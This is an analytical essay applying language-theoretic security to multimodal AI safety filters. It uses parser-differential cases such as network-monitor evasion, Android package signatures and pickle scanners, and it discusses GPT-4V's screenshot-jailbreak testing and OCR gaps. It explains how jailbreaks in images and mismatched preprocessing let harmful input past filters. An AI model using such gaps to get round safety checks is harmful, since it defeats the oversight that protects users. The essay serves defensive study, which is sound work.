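# Language-theoretic security and multimodal safety filters: when the check and the model read the same input differently

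## The LangSec rule and how a multimodal model is filtered

Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, is an approach to software security that focuses on how programs handle input. Under this approach, designers should define a program's valid input as a formal language, a precisely defined set of strings, and the program should check that each input belongs to that set before acting on it. Components that exchange or share input must also interpret it identically. The approach grew out of work on databases and network protocols between 2005 and 2011.

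A similar demand for identical interpretation arises when filtering a multimodal model, which takes more than one kind of input, here mainly text and images. Companies that run such models often add a safety filter, a component separate from the model's own refusals that passes or blocks an input or output under a content policy. The filter and the model each derive content from what the user sent. If they derive different content, there is an interpretation mismatch, and the filter can approve one thing while the model acts on another. Security researchers call this a parser differential when both components are parsers and they derive different structures or meanings from the same input.

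### Languages, recognisers and parsers

One simple language is the set of all strings of { and } in which every brace is paired, each opening brace with a closing one to its right. The strings {} and {{}{}} belong to this language, but }{ and {{} do not. A recogniser is a procedure that decides whether a string belongs to a given language. A recogniser for this one can keep a count that starts at zero, rises by one for each {, and falls by one for each }. It rejects the string if the count ever drops below zero, and otherwise accepts it if the count ends at zero. A parser turns a string into the structure a program acts on. From {{}{}} it would build one outer pair containing two inner pairs.

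Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, name three properties to look for in a parser. A parser is sound if it accepts only strings in its language, complete if it accepts every string in that language, and terminating if it halts on every input. A checker for balanced braces that only compares the number of { with the number of } is complete but unsound, because it accepts }{. A checker that matches braces correctly but rejects nesting deeper than two levels is sound but incomplete, because it rejects {{{}}}.

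Regular expressions, a common notation for checking form fields, cannot check some kinds of input correctly, however carefully a programmer writes them. They correspond to machines with a fixed amount of memory, and no fixed amount is enough to count arbitrarily deep nesting. *Guns and Butter* (Hansen and Patterson, 2005) uses the example of a run of a's followed by an equal number of b's. Any regular expression that accepts all such strings also accepts some string in which the numbers differ. A machine with a stack, which can store symbols and remove them again, can accept exactly the strings in which the numbers match.

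LangSec began with a paper by Hansen and Patterson, who were responding to advice in a programming textbook of the time that rejecting one percent of valid data annoys users far more than accepting ten percent of invalid data. They objected that both are errors, and that a strong enough mechanism removes the need to choose between them.

Hansen and Patterson worked the idea out on SQL, the language of database queries. A login page pastes a username and a password into a query, and a crafted password can change the query's logic so that the database grants access to anyone. The usual defence is to check the password field for suspicious characters. Hansen and Patterson instead defined a tiny sublanguage of SQL containing only the intended login query with two plain strings in it, and tested whether the whole assembled command belonged to it. Their first recommendation was to validate the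 entire context in which an input appears, not the input alone. They acknowledged that programmers still have to design the sublanguage, and that a badly designed one protects nothing.

### The two principles

In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues turned this into a general theory of why some systems stay insecure despite every attempt to secure them. They describe an exploit as a program that an attacker writes as input and that runs on the target's own input-handling code. That code then acts as an accidental computer, which they call a "weird machine".

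Their first principle, which follows from that picture, is to grant input as little computing power as possible. An input language should be no more complex than the task needs, and the parser should be no more powerful than the language needs. If a message format doesn't need nested structures, its designers should leave them out. Extra power counts as a privilege given to whoever writes the input. A page of LangSec slogans adds the matching rule for programmers, "Full recognition before processing". Under this rule, programmers should not scatter checks through code that has already begun to act on the data.

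The second principle matters most for filters. When a system's components pass data to one another, its security depends on their parsers performing equivalent computations on that data. It is not enough for the parsers to agree on which strings are valid. Two calculators may both accept 8-3-2, but one may group it from the left and return 3 while the other groups it from the right and returns 7. An algorithm can check whether two grammars define the same language only for simple classes of language, which is another reason to keep the language simple.

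Sassaman and colleagues also argued that Postel's law, the internet maxim that software should be liberal in what it accepts from others, improves interoperability but makes parsing less consistent. Each tolerant program repairs malformed input in its own way, so two programs may read the same input differently.

A check on SQL queries can fail when its grammar differs from the database's. Sassaman and colleagues observed that several research tools validated queries with a generic SQL parser and then passed them to a database that used a different dialect. Two 2006 vulnerabilities in PostgreSQL depended on such a difference. When a validator assumed one byte per character but the server used a multibyte encoding, the validator could accept a string in which the server ended a quotation early and treated the text after it as commands. Patterson's own tool, Dejector, avoided the problem by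 using PostgreSQL's lexer and grammar directly. This tied Dejector to one revision of the database's parser, so it needed updating when the database changed.

LangSec's own writings differ somewhat on how much to expect from this approach. According to the call for papers of the LangSec (2026) workshop, treating input as a formal language is the only path to trustworthy software that handles untrusted input. Sassaman and colleagues made a more modest claim in 2011, writing that a provably correct parser greatly reduces the attack surface but does not guarantee that a system is unexploitable.

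### LangSec researchers and AI

LangSec researchers have begun to turn to AI, mostly to the parts that resemble conventional software. The programme of the LangSec (2026) workshop on 21 May 2026 included a panel on "LangSec and AI for formal methods". The organisers asked whether AI and LangSec can help each other, and what special connections the two might have with weird machines.

Two papers at the same workshop were more concrete. Hugo O'Connor's *CBCL* (2026) defines a language in which AI agents can send one another messages and even extend their vocabulary, while every message stays within a class of grammar simple enough to parse reliably. Justin Applegate and Andreas Kellas compared three implementations of pickle, a Python file format that developers often use to store machine-learning models, and found 14 new discrepancies. An attacker could use four of them to get a malicious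 file past scanners like those on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. These discrepancies are parser differentials in the AI supply chain, though the scanners inspect program files, not images. Von Hippel and Miyazono's earlier *AI Security is a LangSec Problem* argued for applying LangSec to language models' structured outputs and tool calls.

As of December 2026, no published work appears to apply the LangSec rule to multimodal safety filters. The connection is an inference, and it is risky in at least one respect. A strict parser can enforce the specification of a PNG file, but no grammar defines what the picture shows. *CoordX Types* (2026), which uses LangSec in designing records that agents share, notes a similar gap in two older agent languages, which have an easily parsed envelope but do not constrain the language of the content inside it.

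### How a picture reaches the model

Software decodes a compressed picture file into a grid of pixels, each with values for red, green and blue, then fits the grid to the dimensions the model expects. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) describes, pads the picture to a square and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels. Shrinking a picture permanently discards detail. If the software reduces a scanned page from 3,584 pixels wide to 896, letters 20 pixels high become 5 pixels high. *Hawkeye* (2026), a study of reading illegible text, notes that fixed-size resizing loses fine textual detail and that many newer models accept variable resolutions for that reason.

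The next step is to cut the grid into small squares called patches. A vision encoder, a neural network trained on images, converts the patches into lists of numbers that represent what they contain. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) compares choosing a patch size to choosing a "pixel vocabulary": small patches preserve finer detail but require more computation, while large ones behave more like coarse visual words.

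A projector, often a very small network, then maps the encoder's output into the numerical space the language model uses for words. The language model receives the resulting visual tokens alongside the tokens of the typed text and produces its answer from both. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists the encoder, projector and language model as the three main components of a typical system.

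Many systems also merge neighbouring patches to save computation. Gemma 3 starts from 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The table compares Gemma 3 with LLaVA-1.5 and with InternVL3.5 in its single-view setting. The last column is calculated from the others by division.

| Model | Input size in pixels | Grid of patches | Visual tokens | Pixels per token |
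|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 336 × 336 | 24 × 24 | 576 | 14 × 14 |
| InternVL3.5 | 448 × 448 | 32 × 32 | 256 | 28 × 28 |
| Gemma 3 | 896 × 896 | 64 × 64 | 256 | 56 × 56 |

The last column is only a rough guide to what a token represents, because the encoder mixes information between patches before any merging. Still, the three models start from different data when given the same photograph, and a filter with a fourth set of dimensions would start from data that differs from all three.

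No component in this chain has to convert words in the picture into characters. A photographed sentence reaches the language model as visual tokens, so a filter that scans text cannot check it unless someone adds optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns text in an image into characters.

### Where the filters sit

The simplest place for a filter is in front of the model, where it checks the typed text. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier that labels the user's prompt safe or unsafe, scores it for each category of harm, and leaves any action to the application.

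Other filters examine images. In one *SingGuard* (2026) test, the guard receives only the pixels and must decide whether the picture violates the policy. The results vary widely. On F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards both catching violations and avoiding false alarms, a SingGuard model averaged 0.9141 over six benchmarks. LlamaGuard3-Vision, an established guard, scored 0.0025 on pictures of weapons. No guard scored above 0.87 on hateful memes, where the offence often comes from how the caption and picture relate. *OmniGuard* (2025) covers more types of input, using a single guard to check text, images, video and audio in any combination.

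A filter can also use the model's own computation. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reviews guards that save computation by reusing the serving model's encoder or its first pass over the prompt. It also criticizes earlier work on probes, in which researchers commonly reported accuracy without establishing that the probe responded to the context rather than to low-level properties of the image. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) describes a related method that compares the model's predictions from the combined text and image with its predictions from each alone, and treats an unusual divergence as a sign of attack.

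The last position for a filter is after the model, where it checks the output. *SHIELD* (2025) notes that moderation classifiers can run before or after the model produces its answer. An output filter need not read the picture as the model did, since it checks the result, but the application has to wait for it. OpenAI's developer guide says its service can return moderation scores for both the input and the generated output, but the model generates normally in the meantime, so developers must review the scores before showing the answer. Products do not always use every position. The example configuration in NVIDIA's *Adding Safety Checks to Multimodal Data* checks only requests.

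Safety instructions in a model's system prompt are not filters in this sense, because the model itself has to follow them. They too can become less effective when content moves into an image. In tests from August 2026, *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) found that one such defence still worked on content in images with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but largely failed with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o mini.

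### Four sources of a gap

The notation that follows is this text's own and comes from no LangSec paper. Let x be everything the user submits. The filter derives the content r_F(x) from it, and the model acts on the content r_M(x). Let H be the set of readings that the filter ought to block. The gap is then

G = { x : the filter passes x, and r_M(x) is in H }.

In LangSec terms, every member of G is a failure of soundness. A filter that blocks everything has an empty gap but is useless, so its builder also has to aim for completeness, which means letting harmless inputs through. The functions r_F and r_M do not have to be equal, as long as the filter blocks x whenever r_M(x) is in H, even if it uses a cruder reading. Making them equal is the most direct way to achieve this without also blocking much harmless material.

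For a database, r_M(x) is the parse tree of the query, which one can inspect. A neural network has no parse tree, so an observer has to infer its reading of a picture from its answers or activations, and r_M(x) is shorthand for that inferred reading.

A harmful input can get past a filter that never reads the channel carrying the harm. A channel is one route by which content reaches the model, such as typed text, image pixels or a document's text layer. If a model accepts pictures but the classifier in front of it reads only the text prompt, the pictures go unchecked, contrary to Hansen and Patterson's recommendation to validate the whole context. A filter can also read a channel but check it for only some kinds of harm. OpenAI's *upgrading the moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* announced image support for six categories, all within violence, self-harm and sexual content,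 and left the other categories text-only. OpenAI's current guide says that the model accepts text and images but does not classify audio, and that an application needs to account for which categories apply to each kind of input.

A filter can also read the right channel but transform the data differently from the model. Suppose a filter reduces each picture to 336 by 336 pixels and the model behind it works at 896 by 896. The model's copy then has about seven times as many pixels, so small print that is unreadable in the filter's copy may be legible in the model's.

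Different recognition occurs when components interpret identical data differently. In the PostgreSQL case, the validator and the server read different characters from the same bytes. Similarly, an OCR program and a vision encoder may read different words from the same pixels of a smudged handwritten sign.

The remaining source is wrong judgement, where r_F(x) and r_M(x) agree and the content is in H, but the filter passes it anyway. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) gives evidence that this is common even when there is no second reading. It applied formal verification to text classifiers built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and found regions in all of them where harmful content could get past the classifier.

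An interpretation mismatch occurs only when the filter does not read a channel that the model reads, when the two transform the input differently, or when they recognise different content in it. LangSec draws nearly the same boundary. Sassaman and colleagues exclude from their theory cases where two programs decode the same message correctly but respond to it differently. Even a perfect application of the LangSec rule would therefore not correct a filter's wrong judgements.

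Published scores rarely separate the two kinds of failure. LlamaGuard3-Vision's score of 0.0025 on weapons could mean that the guard failed to recognise the weapons, or that it recognised them but did not count them as violations, and the remedies differ. To learn more, a builder could give the filter the exact pixels that the model received. If the filter now blocks the picture, the transformation was at fault. If it still passes the picture and can answer questions, the builder could ask it to describe what is there. A correct description followed by a wrong verdict points to a fault in judgement, which changing the image pipeline will not fix.

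## Network monitors, app packages and certificates

Builders of network security tools ran into interpretation mismatches in the 1990s. A network intrusion detection system is a monitor that copies the traffic on a link and searches the copy for signs of attack, while the original travels on to its destination. Computers send data in small packets, which may arrive out of order, in fragments or more than once. The receiving computer, or host, reassembles them into one stream. A monitor must do the same with its copies, because a suspicious string can span several packets.

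*Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) showed that the monitor and the host can end up with different streams, and that an attacker can cause this deliberately. The monitor cannot determine from a packet alone what the host will do with it. The host's operating system may discard packets that the monitor accepts, the host may have run out of memory, or the packet may expire at a router between the two machines and never reach the host.

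Ptacek and Newsham call it an insertion when the monitor accepts a packet that the host rejects. Suppose the monitor searches for the word "attack" and a sender puts one letter in each packet. If the sender adds an X that only the monitor accepts, the monitor's copy becomes "attxack" and the search finds nothing. In an evasion, the monitor rejects a packet that the host accepts, so the monitor's copy is missing a letter, as in "attck".

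Making the monitor stricter reduces insertions but allows more evasions, and making it more lenient does the reverse. To prevent both, it has to be exactly as strict as the host. Ptacek and Newsham went through the source code of the FreeBSD 2.2 operating system to see what that would take. They listed eleven points where its main routine for incoming packets can discard a packet, and twelve more in the code that handles optional fields. If a monitor differs from the host at any of these points, an attacker may be able to exploit the difference.

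Hosts also differ in how they handle overlapping fragments. When two fragments overlapped and contained different data, Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.6 always kept the older data. Linux, 4.4BSD, HP-UX 9.01 and Irix 5.3 kept the newer data in some overlaps. A monitor on a mixed network therefore needed several sets of rules and a reliable record of which operating system each machine ran. By inference, a filter that guards several multimodal models with different image sizes is in a similar position.

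Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular commercial monitors and found all four vulnerable to insertion, evasion and attacks that overload the monitor. Overloading works because a passive monitor fails open, meaning that if it crashes, traffic keeps flowing unmonitored. Ptacek told InternetNews that the technology was immature and that nobody should rely on it in mission-critical environments.

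### The traffic normaliser

Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, proposed changing the traffic instead of perfecting the monitor. Their device, a normaliser, sits in the path of traffic entering a site and rewrites it into one unambiguous form before the monitor or the hosts read it.

In their main example, an attacker sends two conflicting versions of each of four letters: n or r, i or o, c or o, and e or t. Depending on which versions the host keeps, it may end up with "nice", "rice", "root" or another of the 16 combinations. A monitor could try to follow every possibility, but the number doubles with each ambiguous letter and passes a million at twenty. The normaliser keeps the first version of each letter and overwrites any later version that conflicts with it. The monitor and the host then receive the same meaningless string, "noct", and the normaliser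 doesn't need to work out which versions the host would have kept.

Handley and colleagues went through the packet headers field by field, looking for ambiguities. They identified 73 normalisations and had implemented 54 of them. They chose to remove ambiguities even when they knew of no attack that used them, because this might stop an attack they had overlooked.

Some of these changes break legitimate features. Each packet carries a counter that limits how many routers it can pass through. Raising a low counter ensures that the packet reaches the host, but it disables traceroute, a diagnostic tool that works by letting packets expire. It can also let packets circulate forever if a routing loop runs through the normaliser. Another change clears the flag that forbids routers from splitting a packet, which breaks the standard method for finding the largest packet a path can carry.

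The normaliser also has to hold fragments in memory until it can reassemble them, so an attacker can flood it with fragments that never form a complete packet. Since it sits in the path, it can fail closed and drop connections when memory runs short, but an attacker may then be able to use it to cut off legitimate users.

After a restart, the normaliser has no record of what the two ends of an open connection agreed when the connection began. One such agreement sets how to scale the amount of data in transit, and the normaliser cannot reliably recover it from later traffic. The safe course is to stop all connections from making that agreement, but this slows fast long-distance links.

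Speed was less of an obstacle. On a PC costing under $1,000, the software normalised a sample of real traffic at 101,000 packets per second, compared with 727,270 when it only copied the packets. When the researchers broke the traffic into tiny fragments, throughput fell from 86 to 41 megabits per second as they shuffled the fragments more.

Some ambiguities also cannot be resolved from the traffic alone, so no normaliser can remove them. TCP, the protocol that carries most internet connections, lets a sender mark one point in the data as urgent. If the sender transmits "robot" and marks the b, the application receives either "robot" or "root", depending on one of its own settings. Both readings are valid, and the packets do not reveal the setting. Handley and colleagues thought this case mattered little in practice, because the protocols they knew of keep the setting fixed for a whole connection.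 A monitor can therefore track just two readings throughout the connection.

### Is a monitor worth adding?

Sassaman and colleagues were much harsher about monitors in "Why Johnny Can't Detect", a part of their 2011 report. People usually install a monitor because they cannot be sure that the host handles its input safely. To predict what the host will do, the monitor has to duplicate the host's processing. The operator then has to know that the two computations match, which no general algorithm can establish for complex input languages. In their view, adding the monitor exchanges one undecidable problem for another, leaves the original weakness in place and may add exploitable bugs. They extended the argument to research on ever richer models of program behaviour, since a more complex model is harder to match to anything.

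They conceded that a monitor may at first have some success against well-known exploits. This concession is larger than they made it sound, because many attacks reuse a known exploit without adapting it to the monitor, and a monitor can catch those even if it doesn't interpret traffic exactly as the host does. Handley and colleagues valued network monitors because a few of them can cover an entire site cheaply, whereas software on every host is hard to deploy and manage. Even Ptacek and Newsham called intrusion detection an important part of a security system, partly because its records can help trace an attack afterwards.

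The evidence favours Sassaman and colleagues when the attacker knows how the monitor works. Handley and colleagues expected that such attackers would eventually be able to evade passive monitoring completely unless operators dealt with ambiguity. Raising an alarm on all ambiguous traffic is not enough, because ordinary traffic contains many odd but harmless packets, including overlapping fragments that disagree. It is hard to say how often real attackers evaded monitors. According to a 2007 post to the IDS mailing list, some product tests covered evasion but were proprietary, so outsiders could not judge the results.

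The verdict is therefore a sound warning against treating a monitor as a guarantee, but it is too strong as a claim about the monitor's usefulness. It also assumes that the monitor must imitate the host. A normaliser makes much of that imitation unnecessary by removing inputs the two would interpret differently. The same mailing-list post described another option, in which the host reports to the monitor in real time how it is interpreting the traffic.

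### Two lengths for one Android package

*A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns* (Ali and Smith, 2023) describes the Android case in detail. An Android app arrives as a ZIP archive. One parser, written in Java, verified that the contents matched the developer's signature, and another, written in C++, extracted the contents for installation. Both parsers had the same complete file on the same phone, so the case involved no network and no missing information.

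Each file in the archive begins with a fixed header, followed by the file's name, an optional extra field and the data. The header gives the length of the extra field as a 16-bit number. The extractor treated this number as unsigned, with a range of 0 to 65,535. The verifier treated it as signed, so it subtracted 65,536 from any value of 32,768 or more. Where the extractor read 65,533, the verifier read 65,533 − 65,536 = −3.

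Both parsers then added this length to the position where the name ended. ZIP's fixed header takes 30 bytes and the name "classes.dex" takes 11, so the name ends 41 bytes from the start of the header.

| Parser | Length of extra field | Start of data |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor | 65,533 | 41 + 65,533 = 65,574 |
| Verifier | −3 | 41 − 3 = 38 |

The verifier started reading three bytes before the end of the name, and the extractor started 65,536 bytes later. Android could therefore verify one set of bytes and install another, while the developer's signature still appeared intact. The two parsers agreed for any extra field shorter than 32,768 bytes, so tests on ordinary apps would not have revealed the fault.

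In *What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate*, Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues (2021) report the same mistake in software for the Snapdragon signal processor, which is used in many Android phones. The code handled lengths as unsigned numbers but tested them as signed ones. To address parser differentials, the researchers recommend generating every parser from one shared grammar, but they add that developers had so far adopted LangSec very little.

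A second Android bug came from an ambiguity in the ZIP format, not from an arithmetic error. The format allows two files in an archive to have the same name and does not specify which one a program should use. The Java parser's table kept the last entry under each name, while the other parser's table returned the first. Android could therefore verify one file and install the other. Web software has the same ambiguity. Given an address containing both foo=1 and foo=123, the Go language's standard library returns 1, while the Django framework returns 123. Both projects document this behaviour, so neither result is a bug, but a security check written with one would check the wrong value if it protected an application written with the other.

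### Certificates and web requests

A certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a named website. A certificate authority issues it after confirming that the applicant controls the site, and browsers use it to tell the real site from an impostor. X.509 is the standard format for certificates.

In 2010 Dan Kaminsky, Meredith Patterson and Len Sassaman reported that a certificate authority and a browser could read different names from the same X.509 certificate. In their example, an applicant who owned badguy.com requested a certificate for a name made up of www.bank.com, a null byte (a byte with the value zero) and .badguy.com. The authority used the field's stated length to read the whole name, and signed the certificate because the applicant owned badguy.com. Some browsers treated the null byte as the end of the name, as the C programming language does with strings,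 so they read only www.bank.com and accepted the certificate as proof that they had reached the bank.

Each convention works well on its own. The authority and the browser belonged to different organisations, so neither could correct the other's parser. But the authority could have prevented the mismatch without knowing how any browser worked, because no legitimate website name contains a null byte and a strict recogniser for website names would have rejected the request. When a check can reject every input that parsers might read differently, its designers do not need to know how each parser would read it.

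That strategy depends on the designer knowing which inputs are ambiguous. At GitLab, a code-hosting platform, the ambiguous input was a web request. A proxy in front of the main application rewrote incoming requests that used the PUT method, which the application used for file uploads. The application ran on Ruby on Rails, a web framework that lets an extra header override a request's method. When someone sent a POST request with a header specifying PUT, the proxy treated it as a POST and forwarded it unchanged, but Rails processed it as a PUT.

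Both parsers found the same method and header in the same places, so comparing their parse trees would have shown no difference. They differed only in how they interpreted the header. The HTTP 1.1 standard does not mention this header, so a proxy built strictly to the standard could have had the same fault. To prevent it, the proxy's designer would have needed to know how the application behaved.

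### What parser differentials have in common

Ali and Smith collected 18 known parser differentials and grouped them by root cause. They call these causes anti-patterns, meaning recurring design mistakes, and one differential may belong to several. The table lists seven of the eight anti-patterns, and the other covers people who misread what a program displays.

| Anti-pattern | How the interpretations diverge | Example |
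|---|---|---|
| Programming bug | One parser miscalculates a value | Signed length in an Android package |
| Ambiguous delimiter | One parser ends a field early | Null byte in a certificate |
| Higher-order differential | A difference in one format causes a difference in another | Invalid characters in Zoom chat messages |
| Different canonical forms | Each component simplifies the input by its own rules | Semicolons in web addresses on F5 equipment |
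| Ignored semantics | One component acts on information that the other ignores | Method header at GitLab |
| Ambiguous semantics | A valid input has more than one possible meaning | Duplicate names in an Android package |
| Ambiguous specification | Standards are unclear, or several apply at once | Underscores in the host part of an email address |

In the F5 case, a proxy and the server behind it each converted web addresses to a standard form, but the proxy kept any text after a semicolon, while the server removed it up to the next slash. The proxy therefore approved one address and the server acted on another. Two components that normalise separately can create the mismatch that normalisation should prevent. In the design of Handley and colleagues, by contrast, one component does the rewriting and the hosts receive its output.

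Ali and Smith used these cases to revise their initial definition, in which two parsers accept the same language L but build different parse trees for some valid string in L. The Zoom case does not fit that definition because the string was invalid. In UTF-8, a common text encoding, the first byte of a character indicates how many bytes the character occupies. The attack used a first byte that indicated three, followed by bytes that could not belong to such a character. One parser treated all three bytes as a single character and the other treated them as three characters, so Zoom's server could find one message where the recipient's app found two. The cause was a missing validation check. Any comparison of two parsers therefore has to include invalid strings that they accept by mistake.

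GitLab does not fit the definition either, because the parse trees were the same. Ali and Smith suggest using attribute grammars, which attach rules about meaning to the rules about structure. For cases like F5, they recommend comparing each program's intermediate form as well as its parse tree. They also found that differences do not always pass neatly from a lower-level format to a higher-level one, contrary to what Sassaman and colleagues had supposed. At Zoom, the faulty characters went up into the server's message parser, back down into text, and then up again into the recipient's parser.

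The revised model is more accurate but harder to use when building a check. Real programs often have no clean parse tree to compare, because their parsing code is scattered among other code. Ali and Smith found one program that parsed its input by running grep, a command-line tool for searching text. When nobody can compare the parsers directly, the practical alternative is to run them on the same inputs and compare the results.

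### Scanners for machine-learning models

In *PickleFuzzer*, Applegate and Kellas (2026) used this method to find their 14 discrepancies between implementations of pickle. A pickle file is a small program, and loading it runs its instructions to rebuild the saved data. An attacker can include instructions that run other code on the user's computer. *Beyond F1* (2026) describes scanning for such files as a primary defence at sites like Hugging Face. This scanning matters because downloads of pickle-based models from Hugging Face rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion a month over the two years to March 2025.

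Pickle has no official specification. Instead, Python comes with three implementations. Two load files, one written in Python and a faster one in C. The third, pickletools, is a disassembler, which lists a file's instructions without running them. Every public scanner that Applegate and Kellas knew of relied on pickletools, while users load models with one of the other two.

Without a specification to test the implementations against, the researchers compared them with each other. They studied the code and wrote a grammar for valid pickle programs. Their tool used it to generate random programs of up to 20 instructions and ran each one through all three implementations. It recorded a discrepancy when one implementation raised an error and another did not, or when the two loaders finished with different contents in memory.

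In a week of testing, the tool found more than 42 million programs that produced conflicting errors. These reflected only 13 distinct discrepancies, all of which appeared within the first six minutes. A 12-hour run with larger inputs added a fourteenth. The C loader disagreed with the other two in nine cases, pickletools in four and the Python loader in one. An experienced code auditor also spent about 60 hours looking for discrepancies by hand and found 14, ten of which the tool also found. Each method missed four that the other caught, so neither list is likely to be complete.

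The four critical discrepancies were those in which pickletools raised an error on a file that at least one loader accepted. In one, the loaders accepted hexadecimal (base-16) numbers, while pickletools expected base 10. The researchers confirmed that a malicious file using this difference passed a scanner with no alert and ran its commands when loaded. Another of the four again involved null bytes. The auditor's list also included a disagreement over whether a very large length was positive or negative, much like the Android bug. Python's developers have fixed three of the four critical discrepancies.

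A scanner that blocked every file it could not parse would have stopped all four, though this is an inference and the researchers did not test it. LangSec's rule of full recognition before processing requires this kind of blocking. The scanner would also block some programs that the loaders run normally, because pickletools raises errors on them. Blocking would not help when pickletools parses a file without error but interprets it differently from the loader. The researchers' tool could have missed such cases, because it compared memory contents only between the two loaders.

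Adding more scanners of the same kind protects less than it might seem to. Cisco ran its own testing tool against the open-source scanners ModelScan, Fickling and Picklescan and found that they had several similar faults. Scanners that rely on the same disassembler can all interpret a file the same way even when the loader interprets it differently.

A restricted loader avoids the problem by putting the check inside the program that reads the file. The machine-learning framework PyTorch has one that permits only functions on an approved list. This leaves no second parser to disagree with the first, much as Patterson's Dejector avoided disagreement by using the database's own grammar. But *DITTO* (2026), which presents a new scanner, favours scanning because scanning remains compatible with the way frameworks normally load models. It also cites evidence of a more basic mismatch, in which a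 scanner and a framework look for pickle data in different places within a model package. Even a scanner with a perfect pickle parser would then miss data that the framework loads, because it never opens that data.

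## Text inside pictures: the GPT-4V launch

In 2023 OpenAI prepared to release GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepted images as well as text. GPT-4V could answer a question written in a photograph, but software that searched only the typed prompt would miss that question. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the company's public account of the model's risks and safeguards, explains how OpenAI tested prompts written in images and what protections it added before launch.

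### From typed prompts to screenshots

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model ignore its safety training. Developers can search typed prompts for known jailbreaks with simple text rules, but OpenAI considered this infeasible when part of the jailbreak is in an image. The company therefore converted a comprehensive set of known text jailbreaks into screenshots and measured how often the model refused them. Because the words stayed the same, any drop in refusals would suggest that putting them in an image caused it.

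OpenAI then trained the model further to refuse illicit requests, although the training examples that the card describes used pictures in place of words and were not screenshots. Outside the model, it ran uploaded images through an OCR tool and calculated moderation scores, which estimate how likely the extracted text is to break the content policy. The typed prompt still had its own check.

With these measures in place, the system refused 100% of the screenshots in one test, which had been OpenAI's internal target. The screenshots came from a dataset of text prompts that the model should refuse. The score is for GPT-4V and OpenAI's refusal system combined, so it does not show how either would perform alone or how much the OCR step contributed. The card's text does not give the number of screenshots or make clear whether they were the same as the jailbreak screenshots.

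The number of screenshots tested matters because a perfect score on a small test is weak evidence. If 1% of such screenshots normally got through, a test of 300 independent screenshots would still produce a perfect score about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A perfect score on 3,000 would be equally strong evidence against a failure rate of 0.1%. Either result would apply only to screenshots like those tested, not to harmless pictures.

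### OCR as a second parser

The OCR step gave the text filter a transcript of the words in the picture, but the OCR tool and the model processed the same pixels separately and could interpret them differently. OpenAI does not describe the OCR tool as a parser in the LangSec sense; that is an inference.

The card contains some evidence that GPT-4V's reading of a picture could differ from an accurate transcript of its text. Outside experts whom OpenAI had asked to look for weaknesses found that the model sometimes combined nearby pieces of text. In one scientific diagram, it merged the label for a type of stem cell with a neighbouring label, "self-renewing division". It could also miss text or single characters, overlook mathematical symbols, and fail to recognise where things were or what the colours in a figure stood for. OpenAI reported these errors as limits on the model's usefulness in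 science. They also mean that even a flawless OCR tool would sometimes have given the filter different text from what GPT-4V acted on.

A transcript is a single sequence of characters, so it also leaves out some of what a picture conveys. The table lists five cases, which follow from how OCR works and do not come from the system card.

| In the picture | In the transcript |
|---|---|
| Text in two columns | Lines may run together across the columns |
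| Arrows, table cells or crossed-out words | The words remain, but their connections or the crossing-out may be lost |
| Faint or decorative lettering | Some characters are wrong or missing |
| A script that the OCR tool handles poorly | Many characters are wrong, or the text is missing |
| A drawing that stands for a word | Usually nothing |

OpenAI tested the last case separately by replacing words in its text prompts with pictures. Better OCR would not help there, because the drawing contains no text to extract.

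An empty transcript is particularly risky because it can mean either that the picture contains no text or that the OCR tool failed to find it, and a text classifier will normally pass an empty string. LangSec's rule of full recognition before processing would require the filter to block any picture whose text it could not read. But ordinary photographs often contain distant signs and blurred labels, so this would block many harmless pictures. A more practical filter could at least record whether the OCR tool found no text or found text it could not read, and send pictures with unreadable text to another check.

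### How often the two readings differ

The best measurements come from researchers who digitise old documents. They have compared OCR engines with vision-language models (multimodal models that take images and text) on the same scans. They usually report the character error rate, which is the number of characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the output, divided by the length of the correct text. The word error rate is calculated the same way, using words instead of characters.

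In *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*, Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026) compared TrOCR, a dedicated OCR model, with the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL on about 10,000 images of single lines from historical English books, after training both on similar material. TrOCR had a character error rate of 1.05% and a word error rate of 3.89%, compared with 0.60% and 2.48% for Qwen.

These figures compare each system with the correct text, but a filter's builder needs to know how often the systems differ from each other. That difference is at most the sum of the two error rates, if the systems never make the same mistake, and at least the larger rate minus the smaller. The transcripts from TrOCR and Qwen must therefore have differed by between 1.4 and 6.4 word edits per 100 words.

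The gap between systems was larger on worse scans. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) used 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship, mostly typewritten and all scanned from microfilm in pure black and white. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) used printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic. The table gives the range of median character error rates in each test.

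| Material | OCR engines | Vision-language models |
|---|---|---|
| Uruguayan archive pages | 5.7% to 20.7% | 1.7% to 6.2% |
| Ancient Greek editions | 4.1% and 7.5% | 4.1% to 8.0% |
| Arabic editions | 3.1% and 24.6% | 10.5% to 20.8% |

OCR accuracy on Arabic depends heavily on the engine. Kraken, trained on similar books, made the fewest errors of any system. Tesseract, a widely used general engine trained mainly on modern or synthetic print, made the most. A filter whose OCR step is tested only in English could therefore work in that script but barely function in another.

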